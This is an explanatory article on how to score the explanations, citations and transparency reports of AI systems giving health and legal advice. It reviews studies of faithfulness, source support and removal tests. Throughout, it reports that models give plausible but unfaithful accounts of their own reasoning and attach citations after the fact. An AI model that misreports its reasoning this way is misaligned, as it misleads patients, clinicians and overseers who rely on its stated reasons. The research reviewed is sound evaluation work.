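# Scoring the Explanations and Judging the Transparency Reports of AI Systems That Give Health and Other Professional Advice

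## What an explanation of a health answer is, and what a score could measure

Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing, and companies offer them to the public as chatbots that answer questions. Many of those questions are about health. In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, 34% said they used chatbots for some health purpose, and 15% said they used them to help decide whether to go to a doctor (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, 2026). When OpenAI opened a dedicated health space to US adults in July 2026, it reported that more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026).

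AI systems usually give reasons for their answers. An explanation consists of those reasons, written before or after the answer. Scoring it means assigning a number or grade to how good the reasons are. Developers also publish transparency reports, which describe a system, its testing, its limits and its oversight, and readers would like to find such scores there. But "good" can mean several largely unrelated things.

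An invented case shows this. A woman writes to a chatbot that her left calf has hurt since yesterday and looks bigger than the right one. She landed two days ago after an eleven-hour flight, she takes contraceptive pills, and her sister thinks it might be a clot. The model advises her to get medical care the same day. As reasons it names the swelling on one side, the flight and the pills, since each makes a blood clot in a deep leg vein more likely and such a clot can break off and travel to the lungs. It links to two medical web pages. One can then ask:

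1. Can she understand the explanation? If the model had written only "risk factors for DVT", perhaps not.
2. Is it medically right? Pills that contain oestrogen raise the risk of clots, while progestogen-only pills, as far as doctors know, mostly do not, so the reason about the pills may be wrong for her.
3. Do the linked pages bear it out? Both might discuss long flights and contain nothing about contraception.
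4. Did the facts it names drive the answer? The model might give the same advice to anyone who mentions a sore calf.
5. Does she decide better because of it? She might go to a clinic today when she would otherwise have waited for the weekend to pass. A runner with a pulled muscle might read much the same words and lose a night in an emergency department.

A doctor can determine whether the medical content is correct without access to the model, and a librarian could check the links. Neither would learn whether the flight affected the advice. An explanation can also correctly report what influenced the model and still be medically unsound, because a model can accurately report the faulty reasons behind a wrong answer.

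### Explainability, interpretability, transparency

Writers disagree about what "interpretability" and "explainability" mean. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) records the traditional usage, in which interpretability is the extent to which a person can follow a model's workings directly, as with a small decision tree. Explainability applies when the model is too complex for that and someone needs a further method to say why it produced a particular output. In a draft taxonomy of AI risk, the US standards agency NIST (2021) instead defined explainability as whether people can easily understand how a model operates, and interpretability as whether its output helps them make a meaningful decision. Other authors treat the two words as synonyms.

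The traditional usage is more useful for scoring because it separates the effect on the patient's decision from the account of the model. In this usage, explainability is the degree to which one can get a correct account of why a system gave a particular answer. Interpretability is the degree to which one can see the reason in the system itself, without a separate account. No one can do this with a large language model the way a doctor can with a six-line scoring chart.

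Transparency is wider, and depends on what the developer communicates. The FDA, which regulates drugs and devices in the US, and its Canadian and British counterparts define it as the degree to which appropriate information about a medical device clearly reaches the relevant audiences. That information includes intended use, development, performance and, "when available", logic, by which the regulators mean how the device reached an output. The trade publication MedTech Dive, summarizing the same principles, says a device has explainability if it can describe that logic. Because the definition includes logic only "when available", a developer could publish everything about how it built and tested the chatbot, and so score well on transparency, while the woman with the sore calf still had no reliable account of why it told her to go in today.

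Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, is separate from the other three terms, so NIST's draft puts error rates under a different heading. The rule "send everyone with calf pain to hospital" is fully interpretable but usually wrong, while a large model might be right nearly every time without anyone being able to say why.

### Plausible and faithful

The distinction that matters most for scoring is between plausible and faithful explanations. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process by which the model reached its output. It can be either, both or neither. The terms were already in use when Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insisted that researchers stop conflating them.

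| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | The model names the swelling, the flight and the pills, and those facts did produce the advice. | The model names the swelling, the flight and the pills, but the sister's guess about a clot produced the advice. |
| Implausible | The model gives the sister's guess as its reason. That is true, and the woman finds it a silly reason. | The model gives as its reason that she flew on a Tuesday. The day had no effect, and no reader would accept it. |

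The woman reads the same words in both of the plausible cases, so neither she nor a doctor looking over her shoulder could tell the cases apart. Jacovi and Goldberg make the general point that if people understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation was faithful, they would not need the explanation. A panel of physicians rating explanations, however carefully, is therefore rating how plausible they are and whether the medicine in them is sound.

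An unfaithful explanation matters even if the advice was sound. Suppose the sister's guess did produce the advice. The next patient has the same leg symptoms and the same flight, but no relative offers a guess, and the model's advice is to rest and keep the leg up. A doctor who had believed the first explanation would have had no warning of this. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since an implausible one at least puts the reader on guard. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence*, raise the same worry for biomedicine. They trace part of it to people's habit of explaining behaviour by beliefs and intentions,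 which works tolerably well for other people but may have nothing to do with how a model works.

Measuring results does not avoid the difficulty, because explanations can help patients decide better without conveying anything true about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system that highlights the words in a text that supposedly mattered to its output. When the output is correct, it highlights random meaningful words, and when the output is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the odd ones, and they do better at their task, even though the highlights reflect nothing of how the system worked. The benefit to users is real and worth measuring for its own sake, but it is evidence only that the explanations look better when the answers are better.

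The health literature sometimes confuses faithfulness with medical correctness. *Explainability in the age of large language models for healthcare* (Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu, 2025) gives, as an example of a faithfulness metric, a test of whether a model's explanation for recommending a blood-pressure drug agrees with clinical guidelines. The test is sensible, but it measures medical correctness. A model could pass by reciting the guideline after picking the drug for a different reason, while a model that picked the wrong drug and correctly reported why would fail. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out judging faithfulness against human-provided answers because a measure of faithfulness has to work on the model's mistakes as well as its successes.

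Any explanation short enough to read leaves things out, so a critic can always find some input on which it misdescribes the model. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose judging faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no, and suggest that the degree may differ between tasks and between kinds of input. For example, a chatbot's reasons might explain its advice fairly faithfully for leg pain but poorly for drug interactions. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) likewise allows an explanation to omit some internal computations, as long as it identifies the factors that made an important difference to the output and correctly describes how they combined. Explanations can be scored against this standard, and the model's explanation in the calf-pain case would fall short if it left out the sister.

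### How a model comes to write its reasons

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the conversation so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. Apart from web searches and other tools, that is all that happens when a chatbot writes "please see a doctor today". The probabilities depend on billions of numbers. Training first sets these numbers so that the model predicts existing text well, then adjusts them so that it produces the kind of replies human raters prefer. Most language models are transformers, which represent each token by a weighted mixture of information from other tokens and compute new weights for every text. This is how "flight" can affect how the model processes "calf" even when there are thirty words between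 them.

A chain of thought is the step-by-step text a model writes on the way to an answer. A model may write one because a user or developer asks for it, with an instruction such as "think step by step", or because its training included worked examples or rewards that made writing out steps a habit. The model then computes later text partly from these steps. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares this to a person thinking out loud, where the spoken steps feed back into the reasoning. Written reasons can therefore influence an answer only if they come before it. If the model gives its advice first and then adds "because of the swelling", it computes that reason from the question and the advice together.

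If the woman asks the model why it told her to go in today, it produces more text by the same procedure that produced the advice. No step in that procedure looks up a record of what happened earlier. The model does reuse some internal values from its earlier computation, so an accurate self-report is possible, but ordinary training does little to ensure one. The training that produces a chain of thought typically judges it by the final answer, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, and a model can reach a correct answer without following the reasoning it has written down. People then read that text as a report on the process because the two occurred together.

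Barez and colleagues retell an example from Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the internal activity of the model Claude 3.5 Haiku while it added 36 and 59. The model used a kind of stored table, with entries for adding something near 36 to something near 60, alongside other machinery for calculation. When asked how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the digits column by column and carrying the one. The explanation was plausible, arithmetically sound and easy to follow, but it left out the table.

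Part of the reason may be that a transformer processes many things in parallel. Barez and colleagues argue that a single line of prose can follow at most one of the paths that lead to an output. In the calf-pain case, the swelling, the flight, the pills and the sister might all push the model towards the same advice at once, and each might be enough without the others. A list of three medical reasons would then give only some of the causes. The evidence for this account comes largely from smaller models, as Barez and colleagues acknowledge, but they expect the mismatch between explanation and computation to persist in larger ones.

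They also describe the opposite case, in which a problem is too hard for the model to solve without writing anything down. The written steps are then part of the computation, and the answer does depend on them. Faithfulness would therefore vary with the task, and one would have to test it for each. Leg pain after a flight is probably not that hard a problem. A current model could very likely give the same advice without writing any steps, so its steps are a weaker guide to how it reached the answer than they would be in a long diagnostic puzzle.

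The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) concludes that the reasons a model states often do not drive its answers. Readers commonly assume that the visible steps show how an answer arose, and researchers do too. Barez and colleagues had a language model sort 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and found that 21.7% based a method or a safety argument on the steps being a true account of the model. Among the 35 medical papers, whose classification they checked further, 14 (40%) did so, a higher share than in the field at large, though the sample is small.

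### Who would use a score

The patient, who has to make a decision tonight, wants to know whether the reasons in the answer are right and whether she has understood them. A published average for the product is of limited help, because her answer may be one of the bad ones. Her own impression is also a weak guide. In the survey by Kikuchi and colleagues, 95% of the people who used chatbots for health called the information at least somewhat helpful, and a rating that nearly every user gives cannot separate good explanations from bad.

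A clinician would use a score to decide how much to check. For example, a doctor might notice that the model's reasons for its advice omit the patient's recent knee operation, and conclude that the model overlooked it. That conclusion is justified only if the reasons are faithful, meaning that they reflect what actually influenced the advice. If they aren't, the operation may have strongly influenced the advice, and the doctor can't rely on the reasons to catch the model's errors. A high score for the cited sources would save the doctor some time checking links, but it wouldn't show whether the reasons are faithful.

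Hospitals and insurers buy such systems for many users at once. OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* describes features the company added in November 2026 to the version it sells to healthcare organisations. A buyer would want to test competing products on the same questions before signing, and to test them again whenever the developer replaces the model. The developer's own figures may not cover what the buyer needs. OpenAI works with hundreds of physicians on detailed marking schemes, and it lists accuracy, safety, communication, context awareness, completeness and appropriate escalation as the qualities that count. These all matter to the woman with the sore calf, but the list leaves out whether the reasons the model gave her were the ones that produced its advice.

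A regulator would use a score as evidence about a claim. If a developer states that its product shows the basis for its advice, someone has to be able to check whether it does, whether or not the law requires disclosure. How much evidence to ask for presumably depends on the risk. Mesinovic and colleagues propose tiers of requirements. Software that drafts discharge summaries would need only basic traceability, while software in the top tier, which sorts patients by urgency with no clinician involved, would need regulatory approval, full transparency and a way for outsiders to audit it. A general chatbot's advice to a woman at home to get her leg seen today looks very much like it belongs in the top tier.

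## Checking the sources an answer cites

The woman with the sore calf gets two links with her advice, and a scorer can check them without anything from the developer. The scorer splits the answer into single statements, such as "a long flight raises the risk of a clot" and "contraceptive pills raise the risk of a clot", finds the source the answer cites for each, and judges whether that source supports the statement. The answer's source support is the share of its statements that pass.

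Checking sources involves more than confirming that the links open. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, distinguishes between whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. A page about clots after hip surgery might exist and support the statement that sitting still for hours is risky, but still be a poor basis for advising a traveller. Source support measures only whether the page backs the statement.

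### Per statement and per answer

The per-statement score is the share of all statements that the cited sources support. The per-answer score is the share of answers in which every statement is supported. If each statement has a 90% chance of being supported, independently of the others, an answer with ten statements has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of being fully supported, and one with twenty has about a 12% chance. A developer could truthfully advertise a score of 90% even though about two-thirds of its ten-statement answers contained at least one unsupported statement. For 90% of ten-statement answers to be fully supported, each statement would need about a 99% chance of being supported.

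The score per answer depends heavily on whether statements lack support independently of one another. If exactly one statement in every ten-statement answer lacked support, the score per statement would be 90% and the score per answer would be zero. If nine answers in ten were fully supported and the tenth had no support at all, both scores would be 90%. Because neither score can be worked out from the other, a developer should publish both, along with the average number of statements per answer. The average matters because the score per answer penalizes long answers, and a developer could raise it just by making the model write less.

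### Advice that comes with conditions

Medical advice is hard to divide into separate statements. A common method, FActScore, uses a language model to break each sentence into "atomic facts". Researchers have tried it mostly on biographies, where "Michael Collins was a pilot" can be understood on its own, but doctors' advice is often conditional. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence telling a patient that her doctors might send her to a specialist if her tests were rare. FActScore extracted one "fact" that the tests are rare, which the sentence mentioned only as a possibility, and another that gave the referral without its condition.

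A lost condition can raise or lower the score. If "Stop this medicine if you are pregnant" is shortened to "stop this medicine", a page that gives the advice only for pregnancy no longer supports it. But vague statements can be accepted too easily. Huang and colleagues found that over-general claims matched many documents in their medical library, and the checking model accepted them as true.

MedScore replaces the splitting step. It gives the splitting model written instructions for avoiding each kind of fault and eight medical examples that the researchers corrected by hand. It also supplies the surrounding text, so that the model can include any relevant condition in a statement and replace "it" with what the word refers to. The model turns commands into declarative sentences and should leave out remarks that no library could confirm, such as "I spoke to your doctor".

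Huang and colleagues compared the methods on 300 answers that a model had adapted from doctors' replies on Reddit. FActScore produced about 29 statements per answer and MedScore 14. A third method, VeriScore, produced only 4, and none from 15% of the answers. Two annotators checked the statements from three answers by hand and accepted 14 of FActScore's 75, 28 of MedScore's 39 and 9 of VeriScore's 10. Three answers is a very small sample, though the gap between FActScore and MedScore is large.

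The method used to split an answer into statements changes the final score. Against the same medical library, the same answers scored 45% with FActScore's statements, 63% with MedScore's and 65% with VeriScore's. When GPT-4o judged the statements from its own knowledge instead, the scores were 32%, 70% and 82%. These scores measure truth against a reference, not support from the answer's own citations, but both kinds of test begin by splitting the answer into statements. A figure for source support is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also discloses how the answers were split.

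### What researchers have measured

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) automated the whole procedure as SourceCheckup, described in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. They asked seven models 800 common medical questions and checked 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported, and some sources contradicted the answer. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported and nearly half the answers were not fully supported. Unsupported statements therefore seem to cluster in particular answers. If each statement had an independent 30% chance of being unsupported, an answer with only five statements would be fully supported about 17% of the time, well below the observed rate of just over half.

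Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes the team's earlier version, which tested fewer models. A language model did the judging there too, and it agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with one another. The questions drew on Mayo Clinic pages for patients, a reference work for physicians, and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. On the Reddit questions, which most resemble what the woman would type, GPT-4 with web search gave fully supported answers only 30% of the time. In one failure, the model recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator but cited a source that discussed only biphasic ones, which use less current. The test was lenient in that a statement passed if any source in the same answer supported it, so a reader might have to search all of them to find the support.

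*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen newer models under a stricter rule. The researchers had a language model generate 222 questions from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. They gave each tested model the relevant sections and told it to follow every claim with a word-for-word quotation. A program compared the quotations with the guidelines, and a language model then judged whether each quotation, on its own, supported every detail of its claim. The table gives the results for six of the models, as shares of all the claims each model made.

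| Model | Claims with an accurate quotation | Claims the quotation fully supports | Claims with full support after a further search of the same sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

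The larger models nearly always quoted accurately, but they often quoted too little. Claude Opus 5, for example, advised low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy but quoted only the recommendation for aspirin, not the week. Only 2 of its 645 claims with accurate quotations had no support at all. When Zhang and colleagues had a model look for the missing details in the guideline sections that Opus 5 had read, the share with full support rose to 85.1%. Its low score of 37% therefore comes mostly from poor choice of quotations, and comparing it with SourceCheckup's 70% doesn't show that models have got worse at citing.

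The support rate also depends on which claims are counted. GPT-4.1 mini's quotations fully supported 36% of the claims that had an accurate quotation, but only 13% of all its claims. A developer could report only the higher figure, which omits the claims without an accurate quotation.

The judging seems sound. Two human annotators, both of whom co-wrote the paper, agreed with the judging model on a sample of 70 cases about as well as they agreed with each other. But the models were given the right documents, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge is close to the best case.

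Results are worse when a model has to find its own sources. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations to real papers in three models' answers to biomedical research questions. The cited paper supported the claim in 37.4% of cases and partly supported it in 46.7%. It was the wrong paper in the remaining 15.9%, or in 10.6% when a different model judged the citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested fourteen models that search the web and write reports. For twelve of them, more than 94% of links worked, and the leading models mostly linked to relevant pages, but the sources might still fail to support the specific claims nearly half the time.

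Some answers cite no sources to check. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that four leading models, used without special instructions, gave no relevant references from the medical database PubMed in 36 scenarios about rare neuromuscular diseases. Two of the four gave no PubMed references at all.

### Real cases that do not support the claim

In law, the best-known failure is the invented case. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) studied a less obvious one. In spring 2024, the study put 202 preregistered questions to Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. All three use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system first searches a collection of documents, then gives the model what it found along with the question. LexisNexis had promised "hallucination-free" linked citations.

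The researchers read every answer themselves. They called a correct answer grounded if it cited valid authority for its key propositions, ungrounded if it cited none, and misgrounded if the cited authority did not support the proposition. In their example of a misgrounded answer, the tool correctly states that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which concerns police questioning. An answer counted as hallucinated if it was wrong or misgrounded. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on more than a sixth of the questions, and Westlaw's tool on a third.

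Many of these citations led to real cases. Lexis+ AI stated a rule about searching cars and cited *People v. Lopez*, which had overturned that rule. LexisNexis's "hallucination-free" claim seems to require only that a link lead to a real document, and this citation meets that requirement. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because a lawyer has to read and understand the case to notice them. They also point out that Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and so had more chances to contain an error. The same penalty on length may account for part of the difference between the products.

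Those figures describe products as they stood in 2024. In a later test, *VLAIR* (2025), Vals AI put 200 questions on US law to ChatGPT, three smaller legal products and a group of lawyers. According to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), the four AI products scored within four points of one another and were more accurate than the lawyers. The test did not include Lexis+ AI or Westlaw, so it does not update the Stanford figures. Lawyers still complain that the Lexis and Westlaw tools cite cases that do not say what the tools claim. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender describes finding these citations in reasonable-sounding answers to questions such as whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity.

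For general chatbots, *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that the rate of hallucinated citations did not consistently fall over eight generations of ChatGPT models. It also cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The tracker is weaker evidence about the models because its count also grows when more people use AI or when judges check more carefully.

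Software can do some of the checking. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, inserted errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and had five AI models look for them. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real, was only 55.0%. This implies that about six in ten of the errors it reported were not real. All five models had trouble with the subtler kinds of error.

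A checker must also decide when a cited source supports a legal claim. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that the authority has to justify the claim in the relevant jurisdiction and at the relevant date, among other conditions. The medical counterpart would be a current guideline that covers patients like the one the answer is about.

### Sources the model did not use

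Even if every cited source supports the answer, the model may not have used those sources to produce it. The model probably learned in training that long flights raise the risk of clots. It could write that from memory, then find a page in its search results that agrees and link to it. The woman would naturally assume that the statement came from the page.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, use the term post-rationalization for when a model answers from memory and adds a citation afterwards. They call a citation faithful only if the source supports the statement and also had a causal effect on it. A hospital that replaces an outdated guideline in the system's library expects the advice to change, but if the model was answering from memory, the advice may stay the same.

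Some systems are designed to write the answer first and then search for documents to cite. Magesh and colleagues suspected that Westlaw's tool did something similar, because it sometimes stated a proposition from an overruled case without citing the case. That would make sense if the software added citations in a second pass and left out any case with a warning flag. The reader would then have no citation for the statements most likely to be false.

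To test for post-rationalization, Wallat and colleagues used Command R+, a model its developer had trained to answer from documents and cite them. The model answered general-knowledge questions from five Wikipedia passages. The researchers took a short phrase from its answer, usually two to four tokens, added it to the end of a passage the model had not cited for that phrase, and asked the question again. An isolated phrase such as "Emperor penguin" adds no evidence, so a model that cites passages for their content should ignore it. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was a random one, 57% when the model had originally marked it as relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

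In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control in which they planted nothing. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. They copied four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but now cited the episode summary, although the Ledger article was still there.

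The control showed that one version of the test can be badly misleading, because an answer that already cites a passage for another reason will usually keep citing it whatever words are planted there. Counting any citation of such passages gave rates of 79% to 90% with the planted words and 100% without them. This casts some doubt on the 55% figure, depending on how strictly Wallat and colleagues matched citations to phrases. The version with relevant but uncited passages did not have this problem. In that version, the model followed the planted words for 9% to 15% of its cited sentences on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three further models, which other teams had trained from the same base with rewards for correct answers, were no more faithful.

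Following the planted words may not be a fault. As Khan and Bhuyan admit, the words really are in the altered passage, and a model told to answer from the passages might reasonably cite it. The test also does not show which source the answer came from. A model could take Ledger's name from the article about him and only afterwards pick a citation by matching words. The citation would then move to the altered passage even though the answer came from the article. To find out, one would have to change the article and see whether the answer changed. Wallat and colleagues list this as another condition that a faithful citation should meet, but their experiment did not test it.

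Evidence from inside a model also suggests that citing a source and producing an answer can be separate processes. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B on simple factual questions, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, and swapped parts of the internal activity between the two runs. Whether the model cited the document depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the document and the question. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences.

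All three experiments used general-knowledge questions, and two of them used small models. They show that a citation can be unfaithful even when it supports the claim, but they do not measure how often this happens in medical answers from current chatbots.

### A record of the search

A developer can also publish how the system found its sources. AskTrip, a question-answering service for clinicians, attaches a record of this to each answer. Trip Database, which runs AskTrip, illustrates the record with a question about Aquablation, a water-jet treatment for an enlarged prostate. The page first shows how the system interpreted the question, so a clinician can see if it looked for the wrong treatment. Several kinds of search then returned 292 results, and removing duplicates left 202 documents. The system scored each document's relevance out of 10. Sixty-five documents reached the usual threshold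 of 6, though guidelines need only a 5. The system prioritized 26 documents, extracted evidence from 10 and cited 8.

A clinician can use this record to check for problems that source support doesn't measure, such as omitted evidence. All eight citations might support the answer even though an important trial with a different result was among the 137 documents that scored 5 or below. A clinician who knew of the trial could look for it in the record and see where it was excluded.

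The record is less informative about the later cuts. Trip reports that the 26 remaining documents included guidelines, systematic reviews and trials, but not why the system dropped the other 39 above the threshold or took evidence from only 10 of the 26. It gives the relevance scores without explaining how the system arrived at them. The record also covers only how the system retrieved documents, not how it wrote the answer. If the answer states that Aquablation preserves sexual function better than older surgery, a clinician can check the claim against the eight documents, but can't tell from the record whether the model took it from them or already had it from training.

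## Testing an explanation by removing the evidence it names

Checking sources cannot show whether the swelling, the flight and the pills affected the advice that the woman with the sore calf received. A tester can find out by experiment, for instance by deleting the flight from her message, sending it again and seeing whether the advice changes. This is the removal test, which papers call causal ablation. It has five steps:

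1. Put the question to the model. Record its answer and the facts it names as reasons.
2. Delete one named fact from the question and leave everything else alone.
3. Put the shortened question to the model in a new conversation and record the answer.
4. Restore the fact, then do the same with each of the others.
5. Divide the number of facts whose removal changed the answer by the number of facts named.

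In symbols:

score = |{c ∈ C : A(q∖c) ≠ A(q)}| / |C|

Here C is the set of named facts, A(q) is the answer to the full question, A(q∖c) is the answer to the question without fact c, and vertical bars denote the size of a set. If deleting the swelling changed the advice to resting at home, but deleting only the flight or only the pills left it the same, the score would be 1/3.

This is a black-box test, so a hospital could run it on a product before buying. The test requires comparing answers, so researchers mostly use multiple-choice exam questions. With free text, someone has to decide whether "see a doctor today" and "get this looked at soon" are the same advice.

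### Five concepts in a newborn's case

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) illustrate the score with a question about a newborn girl. She has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single great vessel leaving the heart, and her mother has a history of lithium exposure and alcohol use disorder. Asked which of five findings was most likely, GPT-4o-mini chose a low level of parathyroid hormone. It diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome, in which a missing piece of chromosome 22 can leave the parathyroid glands underdeveloped. It named five concepts in its explanation, and the researchers removed them one at a time.

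| Concept the model named | Answer after removal |
|---|---|
| Congenital dysmorphic features (the jaw and palate) | Unchanged |
| Cardiac anomalies | Changed |
| Maternal substance use | Unchanged |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Changed |
| Hypoparathyroidism | Changed |

Three of the five removals changed the answer, so the score is 0.60.

The last two rows, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, are conclusions the model drew, whereas the question states the facts about the jaw, the heart and the mother's history. Neither term appears in Bolla and colleagues' summary of the case, although one answer option is a low hormone level. They do not explain what they deleted for these two rows. If they deleted nothing, the model received the same question again and answered differently. If only the three stated facts were counted, the score would be 1/3.

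### Six models on 150 exam questions

Bolla and colleagues ran the test on 150 questions from MedQA, a public collection of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The six models included GPT-4o-mini and two that specialize in medicine, MedGemma-27B and OpenBioLLM-8B. Only 23.3% of the named concepts changed the answer when removed. The average score was 0.212 for correct answers and 0.398 for incorrect ones. Bolla and colleagues suspect that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and then justify them in plausible clinical language.

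Removing a symptom changed the answer 19.2% of the time, while removing a concept about anatomy changed it 31.8% of the time. Pairs of models gave the same answer to 81% of the questions on average but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they named, so a second model's agreement on the answer is little evidence that the first model's reasons are right.

The study also measured two kinds of stability. For explanation stability, each model answered every question ten times, and a program compared the wording of its reasons across all 45 pairs of runs. The models scored between 0.66 and 0.89, where 1 means identical. For stability under rewording, GPT-4o-mini rewrote each question three times, with instructions to keep all the clinical details, and the researchers counted how often the answer stayed the same. That share ranged from 49% for OpenBioLLM to 90% for MedGemma.

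These figures are not reliable to the second decimal place. The mean removal score is given as 0.233, but the per-model scores in the main table average 0.25, as do the scores for correct and incorrect answers when weighted by the number of each. DeepSeek-R1's explanation stability is 0.66 in one table and 0.59 in another. The first discrepancy could arise if the lower figure pools all concepts and the higher one averages over questions, but the paper describes both as the mean score.

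### Deleting quotations from the question

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the models behind three products that patients use. All three developers have since released newer models. The study gave each model 100 MedQA questions. Besides the removal experiment, the researchers planted hints in the questions, varied the position of the correct option in worked examples, and had physicians and lay people rate answers to real patients' questions. Changing the option's position had little effect.

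For the removal experiment, the model had to list up to five reasoning steps and attach to each an exact quotation from the question. The researchers replaced one quotation at a time with the marker "redacted" and asked the question again. They adapted this method from Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024). That paper, *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, found that the faithfulness of such explanations varied with the model, the task and the type of explanation. In the medical study, the results were similar for all three models, with redaction changing the answer for between 10% and 12% of the steps.

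Afolabi and colleagues then separated the questions by whether the model had first answered them correctly. When the first answer was right, removing the quoted passages made it wrong 5% of the time for ChatGPT, 11% for Claude and 9% for Gemini, which the researchers call damage. When the first answer was wrong, removal made it right 31%, 14% and 22% of the time, respectively, which they call rescue. If the models had relied on the quoted passages, one would expect removal to do more harm than good. Rescue was instead more common than damage for all three models, which the researchers take as likely, though not definitive, evidence of unfaithful explanations.

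The rescue rates are based on very few questions. ChatGPT first answered 8 of the 100 questions wrongly, Gemini 11 and Claude 14. The 95% interval for the difference between damage and rescue excludes zero only for ChatGPT, and only narrowly.

The excess could also arise without removing anything. A model might always answer 84 of 100 questions correctly and, on the other 16, choose at random between the right answer and one wrong one. On a first pass, it would get about 92 right and 8 wrong. If it were asked the same questions again, word for word, about half of the 8 wrong answers would become right, a rescue rate of 50%. About 4 of the 92 right answers would become wrong, a damage rate of 4%. In total, about 8% of answers would change. These figures are similar to ChatGPT's, so the experiment cannot show that deleting the quotations helped.

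### Altering the reasoning instead

This experiment redacts text from the question, and the model then writes new reasoning from scratch. It therefore tests whether the answer depends on a piece of evidence, not whether it depends on the reasoning the model wrote. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls the experiment the closest thing so far to a clinical test of faithfulness, but wrongly describes it as redacting reasoning steps one at a time.

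In the calf-pain case, a tester could delete the flight from the woman's message. The tester could instead keep the message and delete the sentence "a long flight raises the risk of a clot" from the model's chain of thought, then have the model finish from there. The model's answer might depend on the flight but not on that sentence, because the flight is also in the message.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, altered the reasoning. They used a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training sets) and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, none specifically medical, and intervened in four ways:

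- They cut the chain of thought short and had the model answer at once. On three sets of school science questions, the full reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On algebra word problems it did so more than 60% of the time.
- They inserted a mistake and let the model continue. One problem stated that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four, which makes 7.2% of the population. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model went on to 6%, found no such option and chose 4.67%.
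- They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, to see whether the model was merely using the extra computation that longer text allows. Accuracy did not improve over answering with no reasoning.
- They reworded the reasoning, in case the exact phrasing carried information that a human reader would miss. Accuracy hardly changed.

On seven of the eight sets, a smaller model with 13 billion parameters depended on its reasoning more than the large one did. On addition problems, models of the same size depended on their reasoning less when the sums were easier. Both results fit the view of Barez and colleagues that written steps matter most on problems too hard for a model to solve without them.

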